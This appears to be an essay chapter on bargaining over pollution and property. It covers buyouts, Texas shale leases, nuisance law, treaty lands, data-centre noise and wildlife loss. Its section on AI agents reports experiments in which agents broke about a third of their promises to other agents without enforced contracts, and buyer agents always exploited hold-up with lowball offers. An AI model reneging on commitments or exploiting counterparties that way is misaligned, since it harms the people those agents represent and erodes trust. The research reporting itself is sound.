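When many people are involved, a single large party can bargain with each of the others in turn. In 2001, blue clouds of sulphuric acid began drifting from the coal-fired Gavin power plant into Cheshire, a small village on the Ohio River. The clouds were a side effect of equipment that the plant's owner, American Electric Power, had installed to reduce a different pollutant. Residents also feared the health effects of fly ash, the fine residue of burnt coal. The village's lawyers threatened to sue.

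Deryugina and colleagues report that in 2002 the company bought the village for about $20 million, paying well above market value for all 90 houses, and the 221 residents left. Nobody had filed a lawsuit, and the plant continued to burn coal.

This case is like the $5 field, but with a village. The company needed the owners' agreement not to sue, and they got a good price for it. An owner who wanted to move, and could not otherwise have sold a house under an acid cloud, did very well. An owner who wanted to stay in Cheshire was in a weaker position than her legal title suggests, because even if she refused to sell, she could not make her neighbours stay.

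The company was also the only serious buyer, which ought to have kept the price down, but the threat of a suit probably raised it. Other buyouts in the review also followed lawsuits or threats of them. Georgia Gulf began buying homes in Reveilletown, Louisiana, after residents sued over contamination in 1987, and the town no longer exists. Dow Chemicals made its offers in Morrisonville, in the same state, after chemicals got into the drinking water and residents threatened legal action. Morrisonville was empty by 1993.

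In other cases in the review the victims paid, and they were seldom poor. Owners of loft apartments in New York paid $11 million to stop a developer from building in front of their windows. Mark Zuckerberg spent $43.8 million on his neighbours' houses in Palo Alto to protect his privacy and security. Japan put more than $500 million into energy efficiency and cleaner coal in seven other Asian countries, partly because the wind carries sulphur from China to Japan. In Santa Maria, California, people living near a foul-smelling feedlot paid its owner to close it, but only because the city taxed them to raise the money.

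The mineral-water company Vittel had the same problem with farms near its spring. Their run-off was legal but put too much nitrate in the water. Vittel bought some of the farms and signed long contracts with 26 farmers, paying them to use less fertiliser. The farmers tried to form a union but failed because some preferred to deal alone, and each farmer's bargaining position weakened as others signed. In this case a rich victim faced small polluters, and the rich party again gained by dealing with the others one at a time.

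Bargaining sometimes failed even when someone offered to pay. Finland, with help from Norway and Sweden, tried for a decade to pay for cleaner smelters in north-western Russia but failed, partly because contracts there were hard to enforce.

Deryugina and colleagues acknowledge that a list like this one misses most small bargains. One of the researchers had offered a neighbour pears to stop calling the police about band practice, and no archive records such deals. The review therefore doesn't show that poor people never buy off a nuisance. But for harms that could empty a village, the recorded payments came from very wealthy parties or from polluters who feared court action.

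### Shale-gas leases in Texas

Buyouts show that some bargains happen. Seeing who gets good terms requires many owners negotiating over the same thing, as happened during the shale-gas boom around Fort Worth. To drill under a suburb, a company has to lease the mineral rights beneath hundreds of houses. The basic lease sets the owner's share of the revenue (the royalty) and how long the lease lasts. The owner can also ask for clauses that, for example, limit noise, keep the driller off the surface or protect fresh water. These clauses matter in Texas because the state left noise, truck traffic and much else about drilling unregulated (Vissing 2015, *Private Contracts as Regulation*).

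*Environmental Justice and Coasian Bargaining* (Timmins and Vissing, 2022) uses these leases to test whether the negotiations were efficient in Coase's sense. If they were, a lease should contain a noise limit whenever quiet is worth more to the owner than it costs the driller. Richer owners will generally put a higher price on quiet, because of the wealth effects that the second view stresses, so efficient bargaining can still produce different terms for rich and poor owners. But two owners with equal means and similar houses should get similar terms, whatever their race or first language.

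Timmins and Vissing combined several sets of records and measured wealth by income, house size and plot size. They estimated race and ethnicity statistically from each person's surname and neighbourhood. Wealth affected what owners obtained, but race, ethnicity and language still mattered after controlling for wealth. Timmins and Vissing took this as a sign of injustice and of a breakdown in efficient bargaining. Wichman and Cunningham (2017), in a review of this research, report that owners with more income and education had more protective clauses, and those with poor English had fewer.

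Vissing's separate study roughly estimates the size of the differences. She had the basic terms of leases signed in Tarrant County between 2000 and 2013. She also had the text of about a third of those signed from 2006 to 2011, which she searched by computer for particular clauses. She then compared averages across up to 296 census tracts, which are areas of a few thousand people. The average tract had 2.3 negotiated clauses per lease. She estimated that a tract whose Hispanic share was 50 percentage points higher had about half a clause fewer per lease, even with house values held constant. When she used language instead of ethnicity, she estimated about half a clause more per lease in a tract whose share of English speakers was 50 points higher.

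Her data can't separate the two, because nearly all the tracts with many Hispanic residents also had few English speakers. House values had little measurable effect on the number of protective clauses in this study. That seems to conflict with the later finding on wealth, but averages over whole tracts can hide differences between households.

Timmins and Vissing found that where owners had failed to negotiate protective clauses, drillers were more likely to commit violations later, and local ordinances didn't make up for the missing clauses. In an earlier version, they described this as a correlation with certain kinds of violation, and the firms that conceded least may also have been the more careless ones. Owners without these clauses also lost money, because buyers paid more for houses whose leases had better terms.

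Harleman, Manohar and Hill (2022), in *Negotiations of Oil and Gas Auxiliary Lease Clauses*, examined nearly 60,000 Pennsylvania leases and found that higher royalties and protective clauses tended to go together. This counts against the explanation that some families preferred cash to quiet, because owners who had given up protection for money should have higher royalties and fewer protective clauses. Harleman and colleagues suggest that some owners may have had more skill, better legal help and better information, though they allow that preferences differ too.

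Competition among drillers also mattered. Vissing (2016) found in *Essays on the Economics of the Natural Gas Leasing Market* that firms already holding many of the leases in an area conceded less to the remaining owners. Good lease terms also help owners only if drillers honour them. ProPublica's *Unfair Share* describes thousands of landowners who received far less in royalties than they expected, some of whom had signed leases they did not fully understand.

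Some people who live near drilling never negotiate, because in Texas one person can own a house while another owns the minerals beneath it. Vissing estimated that about a fifth of properties in the average tract were split in this way. Leases in tracts with more split estates had fewer protective clauses, as one would expect when the person signing the lease doesn't have to live with the truck noise.

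### AI agents at the table

Krier hopes AI agents will bring everyone better information and advice. In some early tests, agents have traded with one another, and the results depend heavily on the rules people set for them.

Imas and Krishnan gave each agent one good and a wish for a different one, then let them barter. Pairs traded easily. With eight to twelve agents, fewer than half of the trades succeeded, because an agent with apples had to find another that wanted apples and had the good it was looking for. A central planner helped only slightly. The agents could issue IOUs, but these never became a currency. When the experimenters set up an exchange with money, every agent got what it wanted. So even agents that all began with something to sell needed an institution that they did not build for themselves.

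In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) had two agents cross a board of coloured squares, paying for each square with a chip of the same colour. On unequal boards, the stronger agent could reach its goal alone, but the weaker one needed at least one chip from its partner. Agents could promise to pay for each other's later moves, but without a contract they broke about a third of those promises on average. When a program enforced the agreed payments, the weaker agent's average score rose by 68 per cent and the stronger agent's did not change significantly.

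Wyse and colleagues suspect that the weaker agents did well partly because the stronger ones didn't see how to use their advantage in a contract about particular squares. When the agents instead bargained over a simple transfer of points, the deals were often lopsided, and a stronger agent that made take-it-or-leave-it demands did well. The models were also old ones, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5.

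Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested much newer models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, in *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents*. A seller can spend $8,000 adapting a machine for one buyer, which raises its value to that buyer from $10,000 to $22,000. Once the seller has spent the money, the buyer can offer $1,000, and the seller will accept because nobody else wants the machine. Economists call this hold-up. A seller who expects it doesn't adapt the machine, and both sides lose the gain.

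A contract can give the buyer an option to purchase at $15,000. If the buyer must pay that price or go without, the seller is safe. If the buyer can let the option lapse and then offer less, the option should in theory be useless. Yao and colleagues compared their agents with people who played a game with the same structure in an earlier experiment by Eva Hoppe and Patrick Schmitz.

| Contract | Human pairs in which the seller adapted | AI pairs in which the seller adapted |
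|---|---|---|
| None | 41.5% | 0% |
| Option, but the buyer may make a lower offer instead | 67.2% | 0% |
| Option, with no other offer allowed | 90.9% | 100% |

The weak option worked on people, perhaps because the $15,000 gave both sides a sense of what was fair, but it had no such effect on the agents. When Yao and colleagues separately asked the buyer agents what they would offer for an adapted machine worth $22,000, they never named a figure above $1,000. Leaving out the instruction to maximise profit did not change any seller's decision to adapt. These were single encounters, and agents that expected to meet again might treat each other better.

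In Hoffman and Spitzer's laboratory experiments, some of the weaker players did well because the person in control was content with half. An owner whose agent faces one of these buyers can't count on the buyer to settle for half. She would need a contract the buyer can't get out of and a court that enforces it.

### What a cheap negotiator would change

The shale leases are the best evidence that easier negotiation would help a poor owner. Suppose a noise limit would cost the driller $300 and be worth $500 to a homeowner who speaks little English. She doesn't know she can ask for one, so she signs without it. An agent that had read every lease in the county would ask for the clause and probably get it. Where owners of equal wealth ended up with unequal terms because of language or poor advice, such an agent could close much of the gap. It might also keep negotiating when its client could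 no longer bear to meet the other side.

It would do less to narrow the part of the gap that comes from poverty, since even a good agent may have to advise an owner who is behind on her bills to take the driller's money and put up with the noise.

Free-riding is harder to solve. Faster messages wouldn't help the ten neighbours, because difficulty communicating was never their problem. But their agents could sign a contract under which nobody pays unless all ten do. If one neighbour refused, there would be no filters, and each would rather be $6.50 ahead than have nothing. For this to work, each must believe that the other nine won't make a smaller deal if she refuses. Each must also have $11.50. If one has only $5, the contract fails unless the others cover her share, and if they are willing to do that, the rest have a reason to claim they can't pay either.

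The residents of Cheshire got a good price because a court might have sided with them. An agent could have prepared their claim for very little money, which would make threats to sue more believable and let people in smaller disputes use them. An agent could do much less for a Texan who owns her house but not the gas beneath it. The driller doesn't need her signature, even if the agent could tell her exactly which clauses would keep the trucks away at night.

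## What titles did against stronger industries and settlers

Dr Octavius Sturges, the physician in Coase's example of the noisy confectioner, had a right he could enforce, unlike the Texan without mineral rights. In 1878 an English judge granted him an injunction. Coase used the case to explain how the physician and the confectioner could bargain around any ruling, but what they actually did was rather different.

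### The doctor and the confectioner

The legal historian Simpson (1996) reconstructed the dispute in *Sturges v Bridgman* (1879) from the parties' sworn statements. Frederick Bridgman, confectioner to Queen Victoria, crushed sugar and almonds in two marble mortars set against the wall he shared with Sturges. Sturges complained in person and then through his solicitor. Bridgman began pounding his sugar before half past nine and tried to keep the late morning quiet, but said he could do no more and stay in business. There is no sign that either man offered the other money. Simpson doubts that they considered it, since each thought he was within his rights and so had no reason to pay for them.

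Bridgman told the court that his family had used one of the mortars for fifty years or more. The judge replied that long use gave him no right to make the noise, because nobody could have sued over it until the doctor, Sturges, built his consulting room. He let the kitchen stay open but ordered Bridgman to stop disturbing Sturges, and gave him until August to find a mechanic who could make the mortars quieter. The Court of Appeal upheld the order. Bridgman solved the problem somehow, and the firm was still on the premises ten years later.

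Once Bridgman could pound sugar quietly, he did not need to buy the doctor's permission, which Coase had imagined he might do. Simpson thinks the lawsuit probably cost more than the alterations. The injunction made Bridgman look for a solution after months of polite negotiation had failed to produce one. However, a royal confectioner and a hospital physician were fairly well matched, so the case is poor evidence of what happens to a weak owner.

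### The landowner and the smelter

St Helens in Lancashire had sixteen chemical works and six copper works by the early 1860s. Fumes from one of the copper smelters damaged the crops and trees of a landowner named Tipping, who had a manor house and 1,300 acres nearby (e-lawresources, *St Helen’s Smelting Co v Tipping*). The smelting company argued that an industrial district was a reasonable place to smelt copper, and that the smelter had been there before Tipping bought the estate.

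English judges had briefly accepted the first of these arguments. Probe International's *Blinded Justice* recounts that a higher court rejected it four years later, because no place is convenient for an activity that harms the people next door. In 1865 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, found for Tipping. It held that people who live among factories must tolerate some smell and noise, but that the character of the district does not excuse physical damage to property. The smelter also could not defend itself on the ground that it had been there first.

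An injunction that November forced the smelter to close, according to *The Control of Alkali Pollution in St. Helens, 1862-1890* (Hawes, 1995). Other landowners hurried to sue. A local judge had already awarded a farmer £11 for ruined crops. The judge thought a victim could claim his whole loss from any one of fifty polluters and leave that firm to collect from the others, but higher courts held that a firm had to pay only for damage traceable to its own works. A farmer might therefore recover nothing if smoke from fifty chimneys killed his crop and nobody could tell whose smoke was responsible.

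The biggest landowners could turn to Parliament as well as the courts. Acid gas from soda works was blighting the land of Lord Derby and his neighbours, who persuaded Parliament to investigate. The Alkali Act of 1863 then required the works to condense 95 per cent of the gas. Many works poured the condensed acid into the Sankey Brook, where it mixed with sulphurous waste and gave off hydrogen sulphide, which people could smell up to eight miles away. The local medical officer believed the hydrogen sulphide was making people ill, particularly infants.

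The Act moved part of the harm from estate owners to people living beside a brook. In 1873 the council asked the firms to stop dumping acid, but let them continue until they found an arrangement that suited them. Alkali manufacturers had served as mayor for the borough's first five years, and the largely working-class town had no organised group to oppose them.

### The landowner who would not sell

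In 1858 another landowner, Adderley, sued Birmingham for discharging its sewage into the river that ran through his ancestral estate, and won an injunction. Pontin (2014), in *Revisionist English nuisance law history*, argues that such orders forced polluters to develop cleaner methods, and that earlier historians missed this because they overlooked how judges used injunctions. A judge would grant the injunction but suspend it, which gave the polluter time to find a remedy and a strong reason to look for one. When a gas company told the House of Lords that nobody knew a clean way to make gas, Lord Campbell saw no reason why the company should not invent one.

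Pontin also explains why Birmingham didn't buy the right to pollute. Adderley held the estate in trust for his descendants and saw himself as its guardian. He did not want to sell, and the trust might have made a sale difficult. If he had treated the land as a commodity, the city could have paid him off for much less than it cost to treat the sewage. The injunction led to cleaner methods because the parties did not make the deal economists would have expected.

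This is good evidence that injunctions could push industry to clean up, but the owners who obtained them were typically aristocrats. Earlier historians, Joel Brenner and John McLaren, had stressed how hard it was for victims of pollution to get any remedy, and that may still have been true for those who weren't aristocrats. A losing plaintiff had to pay the other side's costs. Simpson suspects that many victims moved away, and the law reports contain no record of them.

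### Dams and railways

Legislatures could also take away owners' power to refuse. Massachusetts passed the first American mill act in 1713. The colony needed flour, and the pond that powered a watermill often flooded a neighbour's meadow upstream. Under the act, a mill owner could flood the meadow without permission if he paid damages set by a jury. The meadow's owner lost the right to tear down the dam or sue for trespass, so a liability rule now protected his land instead of a property rule.

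A dam that earns $500 a year might flood a meadow that yields $20 worth of hay. Before the mill acts, the farmer could refuse or hold out for most of the $500, but afterwards he got about $20. This was easy to defend when one stubborn farmer could deprive a whole village of bread. In the nineteenth century, however, the acts also came to cover textile factories, which had much larger ponds and sold their cloth to distant customers. New Hampshire's act of 1868 added 50 per cent to the jury's figure, which would give the farmer $30. The US Supreme Court upheld that act in 1885 in *Head v Amoskeag Manufacturing Co*.

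British railways gained their protection less openly. Most large lines needed a private Act of Parliament, partly to buy land from unwilling owners. These Acts seldom made clear whether a railway had to pay when its sparks set fire to a neighbour's wood. Coase criticised Pigou's use of the sparks as an example and said that the railways' exemption came from the legislature, but Simpson shows that judges built it up from these Acts, case by case.

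The process began in 1832 with a criminal case about steam engines that ran beside a road and alarmed people using it. The judge reasoned that Parliament had authorised the engines and must have accepted the inconvenience for the public benefit. In *Vaughan v Taff Vale Railway* (1860), judges applied the same idea to a wood that had caught fire several times. They held that a railway with statutory authority had to pay only if it had been negligent. Eight years later, another railway had to pay for a burnt hayrick despite taking every reasonable precaution, because its Act did not mention steam engines.

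The Taff Vale company paid for the wood anyway, perhaps because it feared that an appeal to the House of Lords would go against the whole industry. But the Lords approved the exemption in 1869, in a case about vibration from passing trains. Parliament partly reversed it for farmers in 1905 by making railways pay for small fires on agricultural land even when nobody had been careless.

### Did American judges subsidise industry?

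In *The Transformation of American Law* (1977), the historian Morton Horwitz argued that changes like these followed a pattern. In his account, eighteenth-century law let a landowner stop almost any interference with the quiet use of his land, but between about 1780 and 1860 judges increasingly asked which use of the land would do more to develop the country. They made it harder for the owners of flooded or burnt property to recover their losses. This gave mills and railways a subsidy without any legislature having to raise taxes, mostly at the expense of the people with the least power to object.

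Other historians dispute this. William Novak argued in 1996 that American courts kept the old nuisance rules and used them vigorously against polluters. Peter Karsten wrote in 1997 that the inherited English rules had favoured business more than Horwitz supposed, and that many American judges softened them out of sympathy for injured people.

Pollution cases from 1840 to 1864 give some support to each side. Judges were severe with slaughterhouses, tanneries and other trades that had always smelled. A Philadelphia distiller who kept hundreds of pigs lost his case despite arguing that he had been there for thirty years before the newcomers who complained about him. Courts in several states drove such businesses out of growing neighbourhoods, and asked only whether the stench made life uncomfortable.

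Owners were much less successful against steam engines, smelters and chemical works. James Tichenor, a New Jersey farmer, said in 1849 that fumes from a chemical works were killing his plants, corroding his tools and making his family sick. The company denied it and pointed out how many people it employed. The judge refused an injunction because Tichenor had not proved irreparable injury. In Massachusetts, a farmer's expert found copper in grass growing near a smelter. The smelter's expert replied that plants often contain copper naturally, and the farmer lost.

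Some of these judges clearly wanted factories. But they also had centuries of precedent for treating the smell of rotting offal as a wrong, and almost none for smoke from a steam engine. An owner with a good title could therefore still lose because the harm was new. This is a worry for anyone who relies on titles to control future industries, since those industries may do kinds of damage that no court has seen.

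### A price for cement dust

New York kept a strict rule for longer than many states. In 1913 its highest court upheld an injunction against a pulp mill that had cost more than $1 million, although the farmer downstream was losing only about $100 a year. The court said the expense of cleaning up was no reason to refuse him an injunction.

The New York Court of Appeals gave up that rule in *Boomer v Atlantic Cement Co* (1970). Seven landowners near Albany had sued over dirt, smoke and vibration from a cement plant that had cost more than $45 million and employed over 300 people. The trial judge had found a nuisance and put the owners' total permanent losses at $185,000, about 0.4 per cent of what the company had invested. The Court of Appeals granted an injunction that would end once the company paid permanent damages. The payment would also prevent later buyers of the land from suing over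 the same dust.

The judges considered suspending the injunction for eighteen months while the company looked for a solution, as the English courts had done. But the plant already had the most modern dust controls available, and the majority thought better ones would have to come from research across the cement industry. If none appeared in time, a court would be unlikely to close the plant. The majority also saw that the threat of closure would pressure the company to pay the neighbours more than they had lost.

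Judge Jasen dissented, saying that the court was licensing a continuing wrong for a company's private profit, when the state constitution allowed property to be taken only for public use. He would have given the company the eighteen months, and thought it should have considered the neighbours before it built there. He also argued that once the company had paid, it would have no further reason to reduce the dust. The majority answered that the risk of having to pay would encourage the industry to do research. Both could be right, because companies planning new plants would still have damages to avoid after this one had paid.

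The owners did better financially than the first figures suggested. Four of the seven had settled by April 1971. In *Kinley v. Atlantic Cement Co* (1973), the New York Appellate Division upheld an award to one of the others of $140,000 for the lost value of the property and $35,000 for earlier damage. That was nearly as much as the trial judge had originally found for all seven together. But the trial court based the permanent award on market value, rejecting two more generous measures as punitive, and an owner who would not have given up clean air for $140,000 could not refuse the exchange.

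### Noise from data centres

People who live near data centres are now bringing similar cases. *Data Center Noise Is Keeping Neighbors Up — and Fueling Lawsuits* (Fearn, 2026) describes a power plant in Southaven, Mississippi, whose gas turbines supply xAI's Colossus supercomputer. The company spent more than $20 million on a wall, an earth bank and trees to muffle the sound. Neighbours more than a mile away say they still hear a constant rumble and can't sleep, and some have sued for compensation and an end to the noise. *Families Sue Microsoft Over Alleged Noise at New Jersey Data Center* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that families in Vineland, New Jersey, have sued Microsoft and other companies over a site with 62 gas generators.

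These are still allegations, and some may be difficult to prove, for much the same reason that Tichenor's were. Freedman (2026), in *Data center noise lawsuits test limits of local ordinances*, reports that residents of Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, complain of a low, hard-to-measure hum from a Microsoft data centre.

Most of the plaintiffs aren't trying to shut down existing data centres, which may be realistic after *Boomer*. They are also asking to represent everyone nearby who has suffered in the same way, which would spread the cost of suing. They can also vote. About 42 per cent of American adults live within five miles of an existing or planned data centre, and Fearn reports that many states voted in November 2026 to limit or ban new projects. A company that could easily pay damages in Southaven might find it harder to deal with a ban on its next site.

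### Land under treaty

All these owners, however badly they did, could go to a court that the polluter also had to obey, but Native American nations often could not. They held land under treaties with the United States, but in *Johnson v M'Intosh* (1823) the US Supreme Court refused to recognise sales by a Native nation to private buyers. Only the federal government, which also commanded the army, could buy the land, and this kept prices down.

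The Lakota and their allies signed a treaty in 1868 that reserved the Black Hills for them and required three-quarters of their adult men to agree before any of the land could be given up. Prospectors then found gold there. Congress threatened to cut off the food it had been supplying, and about a tenth of the men signed an agreement to give up the hills. Congress deliberately seized them in 1877. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an award of more than $100 million, including interest. The Sioux nations have refused the money because they want the land.

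The same treaty let the Lakota hunt beyond their reservation as long as there were enough buffalo to make hunting worthwhile. By the early 1880s, commercial hunters had killed nearly all the buffalo to sell their hides for leather. Some army officers welcomed the slaughter because it would make the Plains nations dependent on government rations, but most of the hunters were just earning a living. The Lakota lost their main source of food without anyone breaking the hunting clause, since it did not require anyone to preserve the herds.

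Dams flooded some reservations, as mills had flooded meadows. In the early 1950s the Garrison Dam in North Dakota flooded more than 150,000 acres belonging to the Mandan, Hidatsa and Arikara, including most of their good farmland. The engineers wanted to control floods and generate power, and the loss of the farms was a side effect. Congress paid $12.6 million at the time. In 1992 it accepted that this had been too little and added $149 million.

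A treaty protected its holders much better in Washington State. In the 1850s several nations there gave up most of their land but kept the right to fish in their usual places. The state later built roads across the streams. It did not set out to harm salmon, but many of its culverts, the pipes that carry water under a road, blocked them on their way to spawn. The tribes and the federal government sued, and in 2013 a judge ordered the state to replace hundreds of culverts, which has since cost billions of dollars. The Supreme Court divided evenly in 2018, which left the order in force.

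This is the clearest case here of a weaker party using an old right to stop incidental harm. The right had existed on paper for well over a century, but it became effective only after courts began to enforce such treaties against the state, and after the federal government took the tribes' side.

### The Cherokee

The Cherokee nation in the 1820s had a written constitution, a newspaper and prosperous farms, and its treaties guaranteed its land. Georgia wanted that land, especially after prospectors found gold on it. The state declared that its laws applied there and barred Native people from testifying in court against whites, so settlers could take Cherokee farms with little legal risk.

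The Cherokee could afford good lawyers, and hired a former US attorney general. In 1832 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Worcester v Georgia*, a case brought by a missionary whom the state had imprisoned, that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land. Georgia kept giving Cherokee farms to white citizens by lottery, and President Andrew Jackson did nothing to stop it. In 1835 a small group of Cherokee, acting without their government's authority, signed a treaty with federal negotiators that gave up the land for $5 million. The US Senate ratified it by a single vote.

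Soldiers rounded up most of the remaining Cherokee in 1838 and sent them west. Perhaps 4,000 of about 16,000 died, mainly from disease and exposure. The policy was meant to take their land, and the deaths were a by-product. Better food, shelter and timing would have prevented many of them, but nobody in charge would have faced consequences for the neglect, because the people who suffered from it could neither vote nor sue.

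The Cherokee title delayed removal for several years and led the federal government to offer money and obtain something that looked like consent. It couldn't do more once the officials who should have enforced it preferred the other side.

### Tasmania

Aboriginal Tasmanians did not even have a treaty. Several thousand lived on the island when the British arrived in 1803. British law treated the land as the Crown's, and governors granted much of the best land to settlers. In 1992, Australia's High Court accepted that Aboriginal ownership could have survived the arrival of British rule, but that grants like these would have ended it.

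Much of the early damage to the Tasmanians was incidental. Colonists hunted kangaroo for meat, then filled the open grasslands, which were the Tasmanians' best hunting grounds, with perhaps a million sheep by 1830. The sheep farmers wanted only the grass and, like the cattle-raiser whose herd trampled the wild greens, legally owed nothing to the people who had lived off the land.

The Tasmanians fought back, and the harm became deliberate. Settlers killed hundreds of them, though historians argue over the number. The governor declared martial law in 1828, and two years later sent more than 2,000 men in a line across the island to drive the remaining Tasmanians out of the settled districts. The authorities then moved about 200 survivors to Flinders Island, where most of them died of disease. Fewer than fifty of the survivors were left by 1847, although other families survived elsewhere and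 have descendants today.

Resistance gave the Tasmanians some leverage. They killed more than 200 colonists and frightened others off their farms. The government responded by removing the Tasmanians, because it thought it would lose less that way than by sharing the land.

### Which owners kept what they had

| Who was harmed | Access to the stronger party's courts | Remedy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
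| Sturges | Yes | Injunction | The confectioner made less noise |
| Tipping | Yes | Injunction | The smelter closed |
| Townspeople of St Helens | Yes, if they could pay and trace the gas | Damages, in theory | The stench lasted for years |
| Farmers under the mill acts | Yes | Damages | Flooded meadows, with payment |
| Neighbours in *Boomer* | Yes | Damages | More dust, with payment |
| Tribes in Washington State | Yes, in practice from the twentieth century | Injunction | The state began replacing culverts |
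| The Cherokee | Partly | A ruling that nobody enforced | They lost their land |
| Aboriginal Tasmanians | No | None | They lost their land |

How owners fared depended most on whether they belonged to a legal order that the stronger party obeyed. Those who did might lose clean air or a meadow, but they kept the rest of their property and often received money, while those outside it could lose everything. Wealth was a poor substitute. The Cherokee had property, written guarantees and excellent lawyers, but they were less well protected than a farmer who won £11 in St Helens.

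Among people the courts would hear, the remedy best predicts whether they kept what they had sued to protect. Tipping and the neighbours in *Boomer* proved similar complaints about industrial fumes and dust. Tipping got an injunction and the smelter closed, while the neighbours in *Boomer* got damages and the plant kept running. Part of the difference may be that the cement plant was worth so much more than the neighbours' losses, but the same was true of the pulp mill in 1913, and the court still granted an injunction against it.

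Wealth and political voice mattered earlier, because they helped decide who could get a strong remedy and whether it lasted. Adderley could afford to sue a city and turn down its money, and Lord Derby could get an Act of Parliament, but the farmers who lost their meadows faced legislatures that wanted mills. Political voice also helped where a lawsuit could not, as when British farmers got Parliament to make railways pay for damage from small fires.

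These cases are famous and may not be typical. The law reports contain disputes that somebody thought worth fighting, so they leave out people who gave up and firms that quietly avoided doing harm. The Cherokee and Black Hills cases are also better evidence about theft than about incidental harm, because Georgia and the gold miners wanted what the owners had. Titles may protect their holders better when the stronger party doesn't want the land. The culverts are an encouraging example, since the state could give the tribes their salmon and still have its roads. Tasmania is less encouraging, because the settlers had no use for the kangaroo hunters' way of life but wanted the grass it depended on.

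## Why wild animals lost out

The sheep that filled the Tasmanians' hunting grounds also displaced the kangaroos that had grazed there. People have done much the same to wild animals almost everywhere. By weight, wild mammals now make up only about 5 per cent of the world's mammals, according to Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world's mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025). Those on land together weigh about as much as the world's dogs. Livestock and pets make up 59 per cent of the total and people 36 per cent.

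The decline began long before farming. *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna*, a study of the genomes of 139 large living species, estimates that the total number of large animals has fallen by 92 to 95 per cent over the past 50,000 years. The spread of people explains the timing better than changes in climate do. In 1850, wild mammals still made up about half of all mammals by weight, according to Nautilus' *Humans Have Upended the World’s Balance of Mammals* (2025). The Weizmann Institute, whose researchers made the estimate, says the total weight of wild mammals has since fallen from about 200 million tonnes to 60 million, and whaling accounts for much of that.

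The best-known figure for recent decades comes from WWF's *Living Planet Report 2026* (2026), which found that the animal populations it tracks declined by an average of 73 per cent between 1970 and 2022. This is an average across populations, not the share of animals lost. Ritchie (2026) explains in *A 73% average decline in wildlife populations* that half of the 35,803 populations shrank, while 43 per cent grew and the rest were stable. The index uses a geometric mean, which gives great weight to collapses. If one herd of 100 doubles and another falls from 100 to 4, the average decline is about 72 per cent, even though the total number of animals rises from 200 to 204.

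### Ploughs and guns

*The direct drivers of recent global anthropogenic biodiversity loss* (Jaureguiberry, Titeux and colleagues, 2022) compared the causes of biodiversity loss using 163 studies that had each looked at two or more of them. Changes in land and sea use ranked first. Direct exploitation (fishing, logging, hunting and the wildlife trade) ranked second, but the gap was small enough to be due to chance. Land use was clearly the leading cause on land, mostly because of crops and livestock, while exploitation ranked first at sea.

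These categories don't cleanly separate incidental harm from deliberate taking. Logging counts as exploitation, but loggers want the trees, and the harm to animals living in them is incidental. *LIFE*, a 2025 paper on mapping extinction risk, cites figures showing that agriculture threatens 70 per cent of land vertebrate species and logging 46 per cent. A large share of the losses on land is therefore incidental, although people still hunt on an enormous scale in some places. *Increase in wild animal consumption across Central Africa* estimates that people in the region ate 1.1 million tonnes of wild meat in 2022, over half the weight of all the mammals that its forests were thought to support in 2000.

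### Four explanations

Economists usually start with ownership. Under the rule of capture in English and American law, a wild animal belongs to nobody until someone catches or kills it. In *Pierson v Post* (1805), Post was chasing a fox with his hounds across a Long Island beach when Pierson, who could see the chase, killed the fox and took it. New York's Supreme Court let Pierson keep it because pursuit alone gave Post no right to the fox. Under this rule, a hunter who spares an animal so that it can breed may only be leaving it for the next hunter.

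The economist Harold Demsetz argued in *Toward a Theory of Property Rights* (1967) that people create ownership once it is worth the trouble. His example was the Montagnais, who hunted beaver in what is now eastern Canada. While they hunted only for their own food and clothing, overhunting did them little harm, and anyone could hunt anywhere. Then Europeans began buying furs, and each hunter's catch increasingly reduced what his neighbours could catch. By the early eighteenth century, families had divided the forest into territories and were leaving parts of them unhunted in turn. Demsetz thought the peoples of the plains had not done this because their animals wandered too far and were worth less.

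If lack of ownership is the problem, animals should do worst where anyone may take them. Cattle have owners and number 1.5 billion worldwide, which fits this prediction. However, an owner has reason only to maintain the herd, and may eventually slaughter each animal in it.

A different explanation is that animals have no money. People who enjoy having them around could pay on their behalf, but each does better if the others pay, as with the ten neighbours beside the factory. If this is right, we would expect animals to lose out even on land with a clear title, and even where people value them more than whatever replaces them.

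According to Assadi, Katja Grace argues that people don't trade with ants mainly because they can't talk to them. Ants could do useful work, such as cleaning the insides of pipes. Assadi adds in AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* that people might even give mosquitoes artificial blood in exchange for being left alone, if mosquitoes could understand the offer. If Grace is right, people should fare much better than animals in an economy run by AI, because they can understand a contract and keep to it.

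The remaining explanation is that animals lack leverage, so people lose nothing by ignoring animals' interests. If so, people should make room for an animal that can harm them, unless getting rid of it is easier. The tsetse fly, which spreads a disease fatal to cattle, kept herders out of large parts of Africa and so left the land to wild animals. Colonial governments responded by shooting game on a vast scale to deprive the flies of blood.

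### Bison

North America had 25 to 30 million bison in the sixteenth century. By the late 1880s, fewer than 100 were left in the wild on the Great Plains. Taylor (2011), in *Buffalo Hunt*, shows that the decline differed by region. East of the Mississippi, settlers took over the bison's habitat and shot them for food, and the animals disappeared over more than a century. On the plains, where farms covered less than 1 per cent of the land in 1860, hunters killed the remaining 10 to 15 million in little more than ten years.

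In 1870 or 1871, tanners in England and Germany found a cheap way to turn bison hides into leather, and the slaughter began soon after. Anyone could hunt, and no regulation limited the kill. Because bison leather competed with cattle leather in a huge world market, the glut of hides barely lowered the price. A larger drop would normally have led some hunters to quit. Taylor estimates that hunters killed nearly nine million bison to supply the hides exported between 1871 and 1883.

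An owner would have had reason to hunt the bison more slowly. Taylor uses a simple growth formula in which the plains can feed 15 million bison and a small herd grows by 20 per cent a year. A herd of N million then adds 0.2 × N × (1 − N/15) million animals a year. Growth is fastest when the herd is 7.5 million, and at that size hunters could take 750,000 a year indefinitely.

Suppose one company had owned the whole herd, and each hide brought the same profit however many bison were left. The company could shoot an animal now and bank the profit, or leave it to breed. One more animal raises the herd's yearly growth by 0.2 × (1 − 2N/15), so the company would thin the herd until that figure equalled the interest rate.

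| Interest rate | Herd the company keeps | Yearly kill after that |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.5 million | 750,000 |
| 5% | 5.6 million | 703,000 |
| 10% | 3.75 million | 563,000 |
| 20% or more | None | None |

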